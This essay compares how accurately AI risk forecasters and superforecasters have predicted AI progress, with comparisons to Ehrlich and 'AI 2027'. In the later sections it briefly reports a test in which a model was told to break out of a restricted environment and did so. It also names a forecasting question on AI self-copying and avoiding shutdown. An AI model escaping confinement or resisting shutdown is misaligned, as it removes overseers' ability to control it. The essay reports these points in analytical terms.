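In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists or superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. Over four months, they were rewarded for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The specialists remained more worried, above all about AI.

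By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Three of the four AI results are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

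| Result | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists had considered the gold medal 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should have moved to about 79 percent in favour of the specialists. But the specialists' forecast of 8.6 percent was also poor. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made much the same mistake in 2022, when he gave a gold medal by 2025 about an 8 percent chance. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent, and the two agreed beforehand that a medal would count as evidence for Yudkowsky by a factor of two. Their agreement shows that forecasters can decide in advance how much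 a miss should count against them, and that a single result should count for only a little.

Neither group was more accurate over the full set of questions. Both were too optimistic about clean energy, expecting far cheaper hydrogen and much more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had by 2024. As in Tetlock's earlier work, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that recent trends would continue. People's accuracy on the short-term questions was not linked to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. So the sceptics' poor record on AI progress does not show that they are wrong about extinction, and their general accuracy is not a reason to believe them.

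In January 2023 Caplan, who took the other side of Yudkowsky's bet, also bet that no AI would reliably get A grades on his economics exams before 2029. Within three months, OpenAI's GPT-4 had earned an A on his latest exam. Caplan published the grade himself and said he expected to lose. In an essay that spring, the Pessimists Archive doubted that a superhumanly capable AI was anywhere close. That doubt looks much weaker now, but the Archive has not revisited it as openly as it wanted Yudkowsky to revisit his claims.

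Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a public survey of what AI would achieve in 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent, but it was 81 percent. They expected AI companies to earn about half as much as the companies actually did.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

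The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in spring 2023 with a smaller group. Eleven participants, all specialists, were worried about AI, and the other eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain the gap.

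The organisers asked both groups to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The best one they found for bringing the groups closer was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer could be expected to narrow the gap by about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

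Most of these questions are open until 2030. According to FutureSearch, testers in 2026 told Mythos Preview to break out of a restricted environment. It did, and emailed a researcher. But escaping on request is easier than surviving outside while people try to switch the model off, and FutureSearch judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the corresponding stage of "AI 2027".

If almost nothing that happens by 2030 would change either group's estimates much, then those estimates rest on something other than near-term evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to others. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a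 large fall in population or widespread misery in that time. Ehrlich and Simon also argued from broad views of how the world works, but nobody measured how much a good or bad harvest would change their minds.

### Have AI forecasters done better than Ehrlich?

The table sets Ehrlich and Lester Brown beside the AI risk forecasters whose records are easiest to check.

| | Ehrlich and Brown | AI risk forecasters |
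|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Ehrlich's were firm in 1968 and vague later; Brown gave one firm date | Firm for abilities, rare for catastrophe |
| Probabilities | Almost none | Published, and in the AI Futures Project's case revised several times a year |
| Scoring | Left to critics | By the forecasters themselves and by outsiders |
| Direction of error | Too pessimistic about food | Too early in 2025, too late in 2022 and again in 2026 |
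| Credit for the warning | Brown said that China had acted on his | Little so far |

On most of these points, the AI forecasters have done better than the population forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland published a score for their own misses, which neither Ehrlich nor Brown ever did. In its collection of reactions to "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project also invited critics to propose bets, especially on what would follow if AI did start to improve itself in 2027 or 2028. Simon made a similar offer in 1980, but as a critic of the forecasts.

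The case against these forecasters concerns their long-range forecasts, which matter most. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. A forecaster who is careful about next year's test scores can therefore still be reckless about extinction, and quarterly updates won't reveal it. Kokotajlo and Lifland have shown good habits only in the part of their argument that events can correct.

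Although it came with numerical forecasts, "AI 2027" spread because it was a vivid story with a frightening end and a date in the title. Ehrlich's book had also been vivid and frightening. Kokotajlo and his coauthors say they wanted to reach a wide audience, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. They have also started asking governments to act on the forecast, and in November they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause could do enormous good if the danger is real, but if it is not, people will have waited longer for useful things such as new medicines. The Pessimists Archive stressed this kind of loss in 2023, and Ehrlich ignored it when he argued that acting on a false alarm would do no harm. Because the AI forecasters publish probabilities, their readers can at least weigh the possible benefit of a pause against the harm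 of delay.

The latest forecast could also go untested. Since August the group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. This is reasonable, and clearer than before, when some authors allowed for a slowdown and others did not. But if governments or companies slow AI down and 2027 passes quietly, the condition will not have been met, and the forecasters will be able to say that their warning worked. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Institute's 2023 study, where three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates of catastrophe said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

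That could be true, as it was for the ozone layer. It would be easier to believe if the forecasters said beforehand how long a slowdown of a given size would delay their dates. The AI Futures Project could readily do this, since its model can already estimate the effect of policies that limit computing power.
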